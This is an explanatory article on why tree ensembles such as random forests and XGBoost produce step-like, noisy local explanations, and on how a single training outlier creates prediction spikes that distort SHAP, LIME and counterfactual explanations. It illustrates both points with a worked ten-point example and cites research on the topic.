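# Why tree ensembles give noisy local explanations, and how a single outlier can distort them

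## Tree ensembles, outliers and local explanations

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that averages or sums the outputs of many decision trees. The two main kinds are random forests and gradient-boosted ensembles, such as those built with XGBoost. Both predict well from data in tables, and banks and hospitals often use them. A forest may contain hundreds of trees, too many for anyone to read, so people who have to account for a single prediction use local explanations, which describe why the model gave a particular output for a particular input. A local explanation usually gives each feature (a column of the table) a score called its attribution. Part of the demand for these explanations comes from the law. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell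 rejected applicants the main factors behind the refusal.

Tree ensembles can give noisy attributions, so two nearly identical inputs may get quite different ones. A single outlier in the training data can also distort the attributions of similar inputs. Both effects come from how trees fit their data.

### Growing one tree

A simple example has ten training points with one feature, x, and a target, y. The values of x are 1, 2, …, 10, and y equals x at every point except x = 6, where y is 30, perhaps because someone mistyped it. The true relationship is the line y = x, which has a slope of 1 everywhere.

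A regression tree predicts a number through a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold. *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (Biau and Scornet, 2015) describes CART, the standard way to grow one. The algorithm starts with all the training points in one group and tries every cut halfway between neighbouring points. For each cut, it computes the average target on each side and sums the squared differences between each point's target and its side's average. It keeps the cut with the smallest sum, then repeats the process within each resulting group until the groups are small. The procedure is greedy, meaning that it picks the best cut at each step without considering later ones. Each final group, or leaf, stores the average target of its training points, and the tree predicts that same value for every input that reaches the leaf.

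A cut that puts n_L points on the left and n_R on the right, out of n, lowers the sum of squared errors by

$$\frac{n_L\,n_R}{n}\,(\bar y_L-\bar y_R)^2,$$

where the barred terms are the two averages. The gain is therefore large when the two sides are of similar size and their averages lie far apart. In the ten-point example the candidates for the first cut come out as follows.

| Cut at x = | Gain if y = x throughout | Gain with y = 30 at x = 6 |
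|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 22.5 | 52.9 |
| 2.5 | 40.0 | 102.4 |
| 3.5 | 52.5 | 149.2 |
| 4.5 | 60.0 | 194.4 |
| 5.5 | 62.5 | 240.1 |
| 6.5 | 60.0 | 2.4 |
| 7.5 | 52.5 | 5.2 |
| 8.5 | 40.0 | 6.4 |
| 9.5 | 22.5 | 4.9 |

The best first cut is at 5.5 with or without the outlier, but the outlier nearly quadruples its gain. The outlier also removes most of the gain from any cut further right, because such a cut groups the 30 with the small values and brings the averages of the two sides close together. After the cut at 5.5, the right-hand group holds the targets 30, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The next cut in that group is at 6.5 and removes 369.8 of its 374.8 units of squared error. After two rounds of cutting, the outlier therefore has its own leaf, from 5.5 to 6.5, where the tree predicts 30.

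A tree grown on clean data until every point had its own leaf would also have cut at 5.5 and 6.5. In a fully grown tree, the outlier therefore changes the order of the cuts and the value in one leaf, but not the thresholds. It changes a shallow tree more. After two rounds of cutting on clean data, the leaf around x = 6 would have held two or three points, whereas with the outlier present that leaf holds only the outlier.

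### From one tree to many

A single tree changes a good deal when the training data change a little. The random forest, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, reduces this instability by averaging many trees. For each tree, the algorithm draws a fresh random sample of the training points. In the usual version, the bootstrap, it makes n draws with replacement from the n points, so some points appear more than once and others are missing. A point in a tree's sample is in-bag for that tree. The algorithm also restricts each cut to a random subset of the features, by default about a third of them in R's randomForest package. The forest's prediction is the plain average of the trees' predictions, 500 of them by default in the same package. The ten-point example has only one feature, so its trees differ only because their samples differ. The outlier affects only the trees for which it is in-bag.

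Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence. Aragón Mladosich and Croux (2026), in *Robust XGBoosting for Regression*, set out the steps. The model begins as a constant, typically the mean of the targets. The algorithm computes the residuals, meaning what the current model still gets wrong at each training point, fits a small tree to them, and adds a fraction η of that tree's output to the model. Then it computes new residuals and repeats. After K rounds the prediction is

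$$\hat y(x)=y^{(0)}+\eta\sum_{k=1}^{K}f^{(k)}(x),$$

with y⁽⁰⁾ the starting constant and f⁽ᵏ⁾ the k-th tree.

In the ten-point example, the model starts by predicting 7.9, and the residuals range from −6.9 at x = 1 to 22.1 at x = 6. If the first tree has a single cut, the cut again falls at 5.5, giving leaf values of −4.9 on the left and 4.9 on the right. With η = 0.3, the XGBoost default, the prediction moves to 6.43 on the left and 9.37 on the right. XGBoost also shrinks leaf values slightly, but that shrinkage is left out here. Boosting then fits the next tree to the remaining residuals.

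The word "gradient" comes from a more general method, which *Convolution Smoothed Quantile Regression for XGBoost* (2026) gives in full. Each tree fits the negative gradient of the loss, the function that measures how bad an error is. For squared error, this negative gradient is the ordinary residual, so a point that is 22 units off pulls the fit 22 times as hard as a point that is one unit off. Other losses weight errors differently, so the choice of loss matters a lot when there are outliers.

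### Kinds of outlier

The odd point at x = 6 is a vertical outlier, meaning that its feature value is ordinary and only its target is wrong. A leverage point has an unusual feature value, as a point at x = 40 would in the ten-point example. Statisticians call it a good leverage point if its target still follows the true relationship (y = 40) and a bad one if it does not (y = 5, say). Aragón Mladosich and Croux simulated all three types. Most of their feature values ranged from 0 to 1, and they shifted those of the leverage points by about 10 on average. All three types made standard XGBoost, with squared error, predict clean test data less accurately. This is a little surprising for the good leverage points, since they contain no error beyond the usual noise.

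In classification the target is a label, so the counterpart of a vertical outlier is a mislabelled point. Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015) simulated something close to this in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* by giving 80 of 400 points the opposite label to the one the best possible rule would assign.

An outlier is not always a mistake. A target of 30 could be a correct record of a rare event, and the ten numbers alone are not enough to tell. The example is easy to judge only because its true line is known in advance.

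Wyner and colleagues also plot a line y = x with one noisy point, much like the ten-point example, and use it to defend models that fit every training point exactly. They argue that such a model confines the noisy point's effect to the area around it. The ordinary least-squares line through the ten points is y = 1.6 + 1.15x, which is too high by between 1.7 and 3.1 from x = 1 to x = 10. A fully grown tree is off by about 24 between x = 5.5 and x = 6.5, but by at most 0.5 elsewhere in that range.

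Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the task. In classification, a wrong label counts the same however strange the training point was, so a small damaged region adds little to the total error. In regression, the error grows with the size of the outlier, and the straight line here has a much lower mean squared error over the range than the single tree (about 6 against 64). The trade-off looks worse still for local explanation, because someone who asks about an input inside the damaged region gets no benefit from the model's accuracy elsewhere. We call such a region, where an outlier pulls the predictions towards its own target, a spike. Averaging many trees in a forest lowers the spike but does not remove it.

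### What a local explanation contains

Five kinds of explanation are common for single predictions. All of them start from the response, which is the model's prediction as a function of the input features.

A gradient explanation is the slope of the response at the input, taken separately for each feature. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) defines it for the predicted probability of a class. The sign shows whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the probability, and the size shows how strongly. This definition works poorly for tree ensembles because their response is piecewise constant, so the slope is zero within each region and undefined at the jumps between regions.

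*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which replaces the exact slope with a fitted one. LIME samples points around the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model to the predictions, giving more weight to points nearer the input. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation, and they depend on how wide a neighbourhood the user chooses.

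SHAP values come from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who borrowed them from a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing out the winnings of a cooperative game. The method reveals the features of the input one at a time, notes how much the expected prediction changes when feature i appears, and averages that change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

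Here N is the set of all n features, S is a set of features already revealed, and the fraction is the share of feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. A common way to compute it is to keep the input's values for the features in S, fill in the others from a set of reference inputs (the background data), and average the model's predictions. This "marginal" version ignores correlations between features. A "conditional" version accounts for them but is much harder to compute. In the marginal version, the SHAP values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over the background data. If there is only one feature, its SHAP value equals that difference.

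A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input, usually the smallest one, that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have received it with £45,000.

*The Shape of Explanations* (2023) defines a rule explanation as a condition on the features that the input meets and that is sufficient for the model's output. The best-known method, from *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), produces rules that hold with high probability rather than always.

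These methods measure different things, so they can disagree about one prediction without any of them being wrong. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as the reference inputs in SHAP or the neighbourhood in LIME. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

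### Explaining the prediction at x = 5.6

Suppose a user wants to explain the ten-point model's output at x = 5.6. The true line is y = x, so the true value there is 5.6. If the model had learned this line, its gradient and LIME's coefficient would both be 1. With the ten training inputs as background data, the SHAP value would be 0.1, because 5.6 is 0.1 above their average of 5.5.

The fully grown tree predicts 30 at this input, which falls in the outlier's leaf. The gradient there is 0 because the prediction is constant within the leaf. The SHAP value of x is 22.1, the difference between 30 and the average prediction of 7.9. A counterfactual explanation is that lowering x by slightly more than 0.1 would reduce the prediction to 5. An ensemble makes these figures less extreme, by an amount that depends on how it was built.

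All three figures correctly describe the tree. They are faithful in the sense used in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), where faithfulness depends on how an explanation relates to the model's behaviour at one input, not on how it relates to the world. Similarly, *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) calls counterfactual explanations always truthful with respect to the underlying model, because they use the model's actual predictions. Wachter and colleagues warn that such statements describe a system's beliefs, "which need not reflect reality". A user who takes the SHAP value of 22.1 as a fact about x and y is badly misled, even though the calculation is correct.

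In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) distinguish two kinds of accuracy, either of which can be poor. Descriptive accuracy is how well the explanation captures what the model has learned, and predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the relationships in the data. They note that average predictive accuracy is not enough when people want to interpret a model, because errors may be concentrated in one place. For example, if the tree's test inputs were spread evenly from 1 to 10, only about one in nine would land in the outlier's leaf, and a typical error would look small.

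An explanation can also describe the world better than it describes the model. If LIME sampled points evenly from x = 1 to x = 10 and weighted them equally, its line through the tree's predictions would have a slope of about 1.2. That is fairly close to the real relationship, but it poorly describes a model that is flat at x = 5.6 and drops by 25 units if x falls by 0.1. Even a faithful explanation of an accurate model may not show what causes the outcome. Sarpong and Commey stress that most attributions measure association, and become causal only under assumptions that few studies state.

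If LIME's line describes the tree badly, a narrower neighbourhood or another explanation method may help. If the tree itself is wrong around x = 6, another method will only describe the same spike, and the repair has to start with the training data or the way the model was fitted.

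## Why the output of a tree ensemble moves in steps

Each leaf of a regression tree covers a box in the space of inputs. If R_ℓ is the box of leaf ℓ and w_ℓ is its value, the whole tree is

$$f(x)=\sum_{\ell} w_\ell\,\mathbf 1\{x\in R_\ell\},$$

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if it is false. The boxes do not overlap, so only one term of the sum counts for any input. With one feature, as in the ten-point example, the boxes are intervals. The fully grown tree has ten of them, and its prediction jumps from 5 to 30 at x = 5.5.

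Gradient explanations fail for trees because the output moves in steps, so its derivative is either zero or undefined. The derivative of f at x is the limit of (f(x + h) − f(x))/h as h shrinks to zero. At x = 5.6, any h smaller than 0.1 leaves the input in the same box, so the numerator is zero and so is the derivative. For a small move to the right from x = 5.5, the ratio is 25/h, which grows without limit as h shrinks, so there is no derivative.

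### Overlaying many trees

An ensemble can be described the same way. *Individualized and Global Feature Attributions for Gradient Boosted Trees* (2022) treats each leaf of a boosted model as a box with one shared prediction and adds up the trees. The sum of two step functions is also a step function, and it can jump wherever either of them does. Adding trees therefore never removes the steps, but it divides the input space into smaller cells, which are regions that no tree's threshold crosses.

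The number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of features. In *Improving Random Forests by Smoothing*, Liu, Luong and colleagues (2025) give the simple case of an ensemble with one single-cut tree for each of p features, which has 2^p cells. With 20 features, the 20 trees have 40 leaf values in total but produce about a million cells. The prediction is constant within each cell, and *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* proves that the marginal SHAP values are too.

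Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* that, because the output moves in steps, an input with a very high output can have close neighbours with low outputs, and no derivative can be used to detect this. They instead use the standard deviation of the model's outputs at random nearby points.

In a forest of T trees, the jump at a threshold c is the average of the trees' jumps there:

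$$J(c)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t(c).$$

Here Δ_t(c) is the jump in tree t at c, which is zero if that tree has no threshold there. In a forest of 500 trees, the forest jumps by 0.05 if one tree jumps by 25 at c, and by 25 if all of them do. A forest has more jumps than a single tree, and most of them are smaller, but how much smaller depends on how many trees have a threshold at the same point.

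### A forest as a weighted average

There is a second way to write a forest, which makes the role of each training point visible. Since every leaf value is an average of training targets, the forest's prediction is a weighted average of them too:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i(x)\,y_i,\qquad a_i(x)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{m_{ti}\,\mathbf 1\{x_i\text{ and }x\text{ share a leaf in tree }t\}}{\sum_j m_{tj}\,\mathbf 1\{x_j\text{ and }x\text{ share a leaf in tree }t\}}.$$

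Here m_ti is the number of times the bootstrap drew point i for tree t. If we ignore these counts, the weight a_i(x) is the share of trees in which point i falls in the same leaf as x, with each tree counting less the more points that leaf holds. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so a forest cannot predict a value outside the range of its training targets.

The ten-point example has one feature, so a fully grown tree puts each input in a leaf with the nearest in-bag point. The weight of a training point is therefore the probability that it is in-bag and every closer point is out-of-bag. For a very large forest, this gives the following weights on either side of x = 3.5.

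| Training point | Weight for x between 3 and 3.5 | Weight for x between 3.5 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 2 | 0.079 | 0.022 |
| x = 3 | 0.651 | 0.241 |
| x = 4 | 0.241 | 0.651 |
| x = 5 | 0.022 | 0.079 |
| all others | 0.006 | 0.006 |

Between x = 3 and x = 3.5, the weights do not change, even though the input moves away from one training point and towards another. At 3.5, the weight of the training point at x = 3 falls from 0.65 to 0.24. This happens because an input is either in a leaf or outside it, so when it crosses a threshold in a tree, the training points that share its leaf in that tree are all replaced by others. In a kernel smoother, by contrast, a training point's weight typically decreases gradually with distance.

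Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024), in *Why do Random Forests Work?*, use this form to study forests as "adaptive smoothers". A smoother is any method whose predictions are weighted combinations of training targets. It is adaptive if the weights also depend on the targets, as they do in ordinary forests, where the targets determine where the trees cut. An outlier can therefore affect a prediction both by adding its own target to the average and by changing which other points are included.

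*Is Supervised Learning Really That Different from Unsupervised?* (2025) later used the same weighted form for forests and nearest-neighbour methods. Other work since 2024 has more directly addressed the limits of averaging and how to make a forest's output continuous.

### When averaging smooths the steps

In *Analyzing Bagging*, Bühlmann and Yu (2002) explain why averaging over bootstrap samples, known as bagging, helps with hard cuts. They start with a predictor that outputs 1 if x is at or above the sample mean and 0 otherwise. When x equals the true mean, the output is 0 or 1 with equal probability, depending on the sample, so its variance is 1/4. Each bootstrap sample has a slightly different mean, so its step falls in a slightly different place. The average of these steps is an S-shaped curve, and in large samples its variance at the same point is only 1/12. They found almost no gain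 from bagging a continuous predictor with a kink instead of a jump.

The ten-point example shows the same effect on a small scale. If y equals x, the prediction of a single fully grown tree rises in steps of 1. In the middle of the range, the large forest's prediction rises by about 0.6 at 3.5, 4.5 and so on, and by about 0.4 at the whole numbers in between. The whole-number steps come from trees whose samples lack a point. If x = 3 is missing, for example, the cut between 2 and 4 falls at 3. Thresholds can only fall halfway between two training points, so there are 17 possible thresholds here and at most 18 cells, however many trees the forest has.

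Curth and colleagues measure the amount of averaging by the effective number of neighbours, which for a single input is 1/Σa_i². If k points each have weight 1/k, this number equals k. It is about 2 for the weights in the table and 1 for a single fully grown tree.

Curth and colleagues then simulated 500 training points with five features and grew full-depth trees without the bootstrap, so the forests' extra randomness came from the features available at each cut. At the training inputs, every forest had one effective neighbour, however many trees it contained. At new inputs, the number rose with more trees and more randomness, and it rose further as the inputs moved away from the training data. They take this as a measurement of the "spiked-smooth" behaviour that Wyner and colleagues had proposed. The difference between training and new inputs was smaller for shallower trees, but it remained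 when they used the bootstrap. Similar experiments on four real datasets gave broadly similar results.

"Smoother" in this work means that the prediction averages over more points. The prediction can still jump, because a forest with ten effective neighbours is still a step function. The smoothing helps accuracy, but it does not make slopes or other local explanations of a forest reliable.

### When the thresholds coincide

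Averaging smooths steps that lie in different places. How far the thresholds spread depends on the data around them. Where the target changes gradually, moving a threshold slightly barely changes the squared error, so its position depends largely on chance. Bühlmann and Yu prove that the position of the best threshold then varies on the order of n^(−1/3), where n is the number of training points. At a sudden jump in noise-free data, a threshold on the wrong side of any training point causes a large error. Liu and colleagues show that the position then varies only on the order of 1/n.

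With 1,000 points, these two rates are 0.1 and 0.001, ignoring constants that depend on the data. Both results describe collecting new data, whereas a forest resamples one fixed dataset. The figures therefore do not carry over exactly, but thresholds should still be more scattered along a slope than at a cliff.

A tree fits an outlier with two large steps close together, one on each side of it. In the ten-point example, about 65% of bootstrap samples contain the outlier. Among the fully grown trees built on those samples, 63% have the left edge of the outlier's leaf at exactly 5.5, and another 25% have it at 5.0. The steps are too large and fall in too few places to blend into a slope. Adding trees does not help, because the percentages stay the same.

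O'Connell (2026), in *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures*, gives a more general account of what averaging cannot remove. With the training inputs fixed and the targets random, the variance of a forest of B trees at x is

$$\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\hat f_B(x)\bigr)=\frac1B\,\sigma_T^2(x)+\frac{B-1}{B}\,C_T(x),$$

where σ_T²(x) is the variance of one tree's prediction and C_T(x) is the covariance between two trees. As B grows the first term vanishes, but the second approaches C_T(x), which O'Connell proves is positive under mild conditions. In a simulation with 400 training points and ten features, the total variance settled within 1.3% of a separate estimate of this floor.

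The floor has two sources. Trees reuse the same training points, so noise in one target affects many trees. They also tend to make the same cuts, which O'Connell calls partition alignment, even if they share no training points. The formula measures how much a prediction changes when the targets change, not the size of a jump as x moves. But alignment matters for both, since trees that cut in the same place also jump there.

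Letting each cut choose from fewer features can weaken alignment. If two trees each draw q of p features at random for a cut, they share q²/p features on average. With nine features, that is one shared feature for q = 3 and four for q = 6. But trees with less choice also make worse cuts. In the simulation by Curth and colleagues, prediction error first fell and then rose as they increased the randomness. Restricting the choice also doesn't help in the ten-point example, which has only one feature.

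### Steps in a boosted sum

Boosting fits each tree to the residuals of the earlier ones, so each tree's cuts depend on the cuts before them. In the ten-point example with η = 0.3, the first single-cut tree leaves a step of 2.9 at x = 5.5. A cut at 5.5 still gives the largest gain after that, so the second and third trees cut there too, and the step grows to 5.0 and then 6.4. The fourth tree is the first to cut elsewhere, at 6.5. If y had equalled x throughout, the second tree would have cut at 4.5 or 6.5.

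A forest divides every tree's jump by the number of trees. Boosting multiplies each jump by the learning rate η and adds it to the total, so repeated cuts in one place add up to a large step. A later tree may reduce that step if it is too large for the training data, but boosting is not designed to make the output smooth between training points. Curth and colleagues found that as trees are added, forests average over more neighbours and boosted ensembles over fewer.

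Geertsema and Lu showed in *AXIL* (2023) that the prediction of a boosted model with squared error is also a weighted sum of training targets. The weights add up to 1, like those of a forest, but some can be negative. This is because each new tree averages residuals, which are targets minus earlier predictions. Those predictions are themselves weighted sums of targets, so subtracting them gives those targets a minus sign. As a result, a boosted model can predict values above or below every target in its training data.

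Each of these weights gives the change in a prediction if one target rose by one unit and every threshold stayed where it was. Retraining could move the thresholds too, but the weights were still a good guide to influence in practice. Geertsema and Lu removed the training points with the largest weights and retrained the model. On 14 of 20 datasets, this changed the predictions more than using any of three competing rankings did. The exact form does not generally extend to boosted classifiers that use the usual logarithmic loss.

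### When a step is right

Some relationships have real jumps. If a benefit starts at age 65, the correct response has a step at 65, and a smooth model will blur it over the ages on either side. Averaging can also blur real detail. When Curth and colleagues simulated targets with no noise, the bootstrap made forests less accurate at the training inputs, because trees grown without it reproduced those targets exactly.

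Liu and colleagues compared forests with Gaussian processes, which are smooth models. The version they used assumes the same degree of smoothness everywhere. On nine of ten datasets, with 50 to 500 training points, the Gaussian process had a higher average error than a forest of only ten trees. On stock portfolio data, its mean squared error was about five times the forest's.

Smoothing the output of the same ten-tree forests lowered the error in more than 90% of cases, so the jumps themselves can't account for all of the forest's advantage. On most of these datasets, the advantage probably came from using small leaves where the target changes quickly and large ones elsewhere, which smoothing after training largely preserves. The benefit of smoothing was less reliable on a set of property prices, where it lowered the error by about 3%, while using 100 trees instead lowered it by 7%.

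## What one outlier does to a random forest

Small leaves help a forest where the target really changes quickly. An outlier's target differs sharply from those of its neighbours, which looks like a quick change, so trees tend to put the outlier in a small leaf too.

### How the outlier gets its own leaf

Suppose a group of m training points contains one outlier, and its target lies a distance d from the average of the others. For a cut that separates the outlier from the rest, the earlier formula for the gain becomes

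$$\frac{m-1}{m}\,d^2.$$

Doubling the outlier's distance d quadruples the gain from this cut, because d is squared. In the ten-point example, the cut at 6.5 has m = 5 and d = 21.5, which gives the gain of 369.8. If the target at x = 6 had been 6, the gain from the best cut in the same group would have been only 7.5.

A single cut can isolate the outlier only if the outlier lies at the edge of its group. In the example, it starts in the middle, and the first cut, at 5.5, puts it at an edge. With several features, the outlier only needs to have the group's largest or smallest value of one of them, so a tree may be able to isolate it sooner. Its leaf can then be narrow in one feature and long in the others. Wyner and colleagues plotted six trees from a forest with two features, and the regions around mislabelled points were often thin strips. An input far from the outlier in one feature can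 therefore share its leaf if their values of the other feature nearly match.

*Median of Forests for Robust Density Estimation* (2025) points out that in a simpler case, forests that estimate densities from random partitions, an outlier affects a tree's estimate only within its own cell. In a regression tree, the outlier also affects where the cuts go, so its influence can reach further when the tree has few cuts. After two rounds of cutting on clean data, the right half of the ten-point example could have leaves holding the points 6–7 and 8–10, and the prediction at x = 10 would be 9. With the outlier, the second cut isolates x = 6 and leaves 7–10 together, so the prediction at x = 10 is 8.5. A fully grown tree has enough cuts to avoid this problem.

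### How high and how wide the spike is

Fully grown trees are common in practice. The popular Python library scikit-learn grows them by default (Arnould, Boyer and Scornet, 2022, *Is interpolation benign for random forest regression?*).

In the ten-point example, the outlier is the nearest training point for x between 5.5 and 6.5, so every fully grown tree whose bootstrap sample includes it predicts 30 there. Each of the ten bootstrap draws misses the outlier with probability 0.9, so a tree's sample includes it with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.651. In a large forest, this is also the outlier's weight in the prediction. Its target is 24 too high, so it raises the prediction by 0.651 × 24 = 15.6. At x = 5.6, the forest predicts 21.4 instead of the 5.8 it would predict if trained on clean data.

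Between 5 and 5.5, the training point at x = 5 is closer than the outlier, so the outlier sets a tree's prediction only if the bootstrap sample includes the outlier and leaves out x = 5. This happens with probability 0.9¹⁰ − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.241, so the outlier raises the forest's prediction by 5.8. The same holds between 6.5 and 7. In the next half-unit on each side, the sample has to leave out two closer points, so the probability falls to 0.079 and the increase to 1.9.

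In a single fully grown tree, the outlier creates a spike 24 units high and one unit wide. The forest's spike is lower but wider, and it also adds an area of about 24 under the response, so averaging spreads the error out without removing it.

With 500 trees, the increase between 5.5 and 6.5 is usually within about 1 of 15.6, and adding trees brings it closer to that value. Adding data doesn't lower the spike much either, because the probability that a given point is in-bag approaches 0.632 as the number of training points grows. With 1,000 points spread evenly over the same range, the same outlier would still raise the prediction by about 15.2 at its own position, but the highest part of the spike would be only about 0.009 wide.

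The height also has no upper limit. In fully grown trees with one feature, the thresholds do not depend on the targets, so the outlier keeps the same weight however extreme it is. If its target were 60, it would raise the prediction by 35.2. *Interpretable Network-assisted Random Forest+* (2025) reports a related experiment with a more complex forest-based model. The paper altered the target of one randomly chosen training point by four different amounts and estimated how much leaving that point out would change the test predictions. The estimated change grew with the size of the alteration. For the two largest alterations, the altered point almost always had more influence than any other.

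### Leaf size and subsample fraction

A minimum leaf size lowers the spike by averaging the outlier with other points. If a single tree grown on all ten points must keep at least five in each leaf, it can split only at 5.5. The right-hand leaf then predicts 12.8, instead of the 8 it would predict from clean data. The increase of 4.8 is a fifth of the 24 in the fully grown tree, but it affects half the range. At x = 9, for example, the outlier raises this tree's prediction by 4.8 and the bootstrap forest's by only about 0.1.

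The other control is the subsample fraction. A forest can grow each tree on a fixed share of the training points, drawn without replacement, instead of on a bootstrap sample. The outlier is then in-bag for that share of the trees. The table shows how much the outlier raises the prediction in very large forests of fully grown trees.

| Values of x | One tree on all points | Bootstrap forest | Forest with 80% subsamples | Forest with 20% subsamples |
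|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 to 6.5 | 24 | 15.6 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| 5 to 5.5 and 6.5 to 7 | 0 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 4.5 to 5 and 7 to 7.5 | 0 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| 4 to 4.5 and 7.5 to 8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 3.5 to 4 and 8 to 8.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.7 |

With 20% subsamples, each tree is trained on only two of the ten points, and the spike turns into a broad hump. The forest also becomes less accurate where there is no outlier. Trained on clean data, it would predict 7.3 at x = 10, while the bootstrap forest would predict 9.5. This loss of accuracy is smaller in large datasets, since a fifth of 1,000 points is still enough to describe a simple slope.

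Larger leaves do not always reduce accuracy much. In one simulation with 500 training points, Curth and colleagues limited the trees to 100, 200 or 500 leaves. The forests fitted the training data to very different degrees, but their errors on new inputs were almost the same. Someone who cares about explanations could have chosen the larger leaves here while losing almost no accuracy.

A minimum leaf size that flattens an outlier's spike does more harm if the true relationship has narrow jumps, because it can also flatten a real jump of the same width. A single training point is not enough to tell the two apart. *When do Random Forests work?* (2025) describes earlier work on these jumps, or "hidden patterns". According to that work, forests can capture them because each cut considers only a random subset of the features, whereas bagged trees without this restriction cannot.

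The shape of the leaves matters as well as their size. *On the pointwise and sup-norm errors for local regression estimators* (Bettinger, Portier and Saumard, 2025) splits a tree's error at a single input into two parts. The error due to noise shrinks with the square root of the number of points in the leaf, and the error due to real variation in the target grows with the leaf's diameter. The paper cites earlier results showing that CART can fail to approach the right value at particular inputs even when its average error goes to zero.

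To fix this, they require a minimum number of points in each leaf and limit the ratio of the leaf's longest side to its shortest, which rules out thin strips. They prove that trees grown this way have nearly the best possible worst-case error for targets that change gradually. The proof covers single trees and assumes that very large errors in the target are extremely rare, so it guarantees little when the data contain a typing error like the 30 at x = 6.

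### When the forest predicts a logarithm

An outlier can do much more damage if the forest predicts a logarithm, because converting the prediction back to an ordinary number magnifies large errors. Ghosal and Hooker (2021) found this when modelling counts in *Generalised Boosted Forests*. Their boosting method starts from a constant and adds two random forests instead of many small trees, and every step works with the logarithm of the expected count.

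The simulation had 1,000 training points with 15 features, five of which affected the expected count. A few very large counts were outliers but not mistakes, because they were correct draws from the simulated distribution. In one run, the mean squared errors on the test points were as follows.

| Stage | Log scale, 20% subsamples | Log scale, 80% subsamples | Counts, 20% subsamples | Counts, 80% subsamples |
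|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.09 | 2.09 | 90 | 90 |
| After the first forest | 1.38 | 1.21 | 44 | 455 |
| After the second forest | 0.71 | 0.51 | 28 | 174 |

The first forest was slightly better on the log scale with 80% subsamples than with 20% subsamples. On the scale of the counts, however, its mean squared error was 455 instead of 44, and five times as large as that of the constant. Ghosal and Hooker traced this to one test point with a prediction far above its true value. With around a hundred test points, a single error of about 200 would be enough to cause the increase. With 80% subsamples, this test point shared leaves with the extreme training points more often than a randomly chosen one did. With 20% subsamples, both shared leaves with them much less often.

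The first forest is trained on y/μ − 1, where y is a training count and μ is the initial constant. If μ is 9, an outlier with a count of 90 has a training value of 9. If the outlier has a weight of 0.1 at a nearby input, it adds 0.9 to the logarithm of the predicted count, which multiplies the count by about 2.5, from 9 to 22. A weight of 0.4 adds 3.6 and multiplies the count by about 37, to 329, well above the outlier's own count of 90. This calculation leaves out the other training points, but it shows why a moderate change in the subsample fraction can have such a large effect.

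Ghosal and Hooker chose this run to illustrate the problem. Across 200 runs, the increase in error appeared only some of the time, when subsample fractions were high and expected counts were large. It disappeared when they switched to a relationship that levelled off away from the centre and so produced fewer extreme values.

Their results on real data were also mixed. The first forest raised the mean squared error from 0.70 to 5.20 on a solar flare dataset, where most counts are zero and the rest lie between 1 and 8, but lowered it from 10.4 to 4.7 on an abalone dataset. They did not trace the solar flare result to particular training points, so outliers are only a plausible cause.

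### Does the damage stay local?

Wyner and colleagues make the main argument against worrying about spikes. They call the response of a forest of fully grown trees "spiked-smooth" because it fits noise in very small regions and is smooth elsewhere. Each tree makes errors around the noisy points, but these errors cover different areas in different trees, so averaging shrinks them to the areas where most trees make the same error.

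In their simplest test, they spread 400 points, 80 of them mislabelled, over a square with no pattern to learn. The best possible rule gives every input the majority label. A forest of 500 trees did so in 94% of the square, compared with 87% for AdaBoost, a boosting method, and 79% for a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the nearest training point. The forest was wrong in the other 6%, or an average of 0.075% of the square for each mislabelled point. An equal share of the square would be 0.25% per point, so each wrong label affected less than a third of its share on average. Under the nearest-neighbour rule, each affected about a full share.

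The forest also did well when there was a pattern to learn. In a test with 1,000 points and a circular boundary between the classes, its error rate was about 13%, compared with 20% for the nearest-neighbour rule and 18% for a single pruned tree. The lowest possible error rate was 10%. On recordings of vowels, flipping 100 of about 3,800 training labels raised the forest's test error from 9.4% to 10.0%, while the nearest-neighbour error rose from 10.5% to 12.6%. In five other datasets, flipping 5% of the labels raised the forest's error by between 0.3 and 0.7 percentage points.

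These results are good evidence that a few wrong labels barely affect a forest's average accuracy, but weaker evidence about its predictions near any particular wrong label, which are what matter when explaining a prediction there. In a test with 20 features, Wyner and colleagues flipped 1,000 of 5,000 labels, and the forest classified all but one of 10,000 random test inputs correctly. But random inputs in 20 dimensions are almost never close to a training point. In a cube with sides of length 1, two random points are about 1.8 apart on average. Wyner and colleagues also tested AdaBoost, but not the forest, on inputs only 0.1 away from the mislabelled points.

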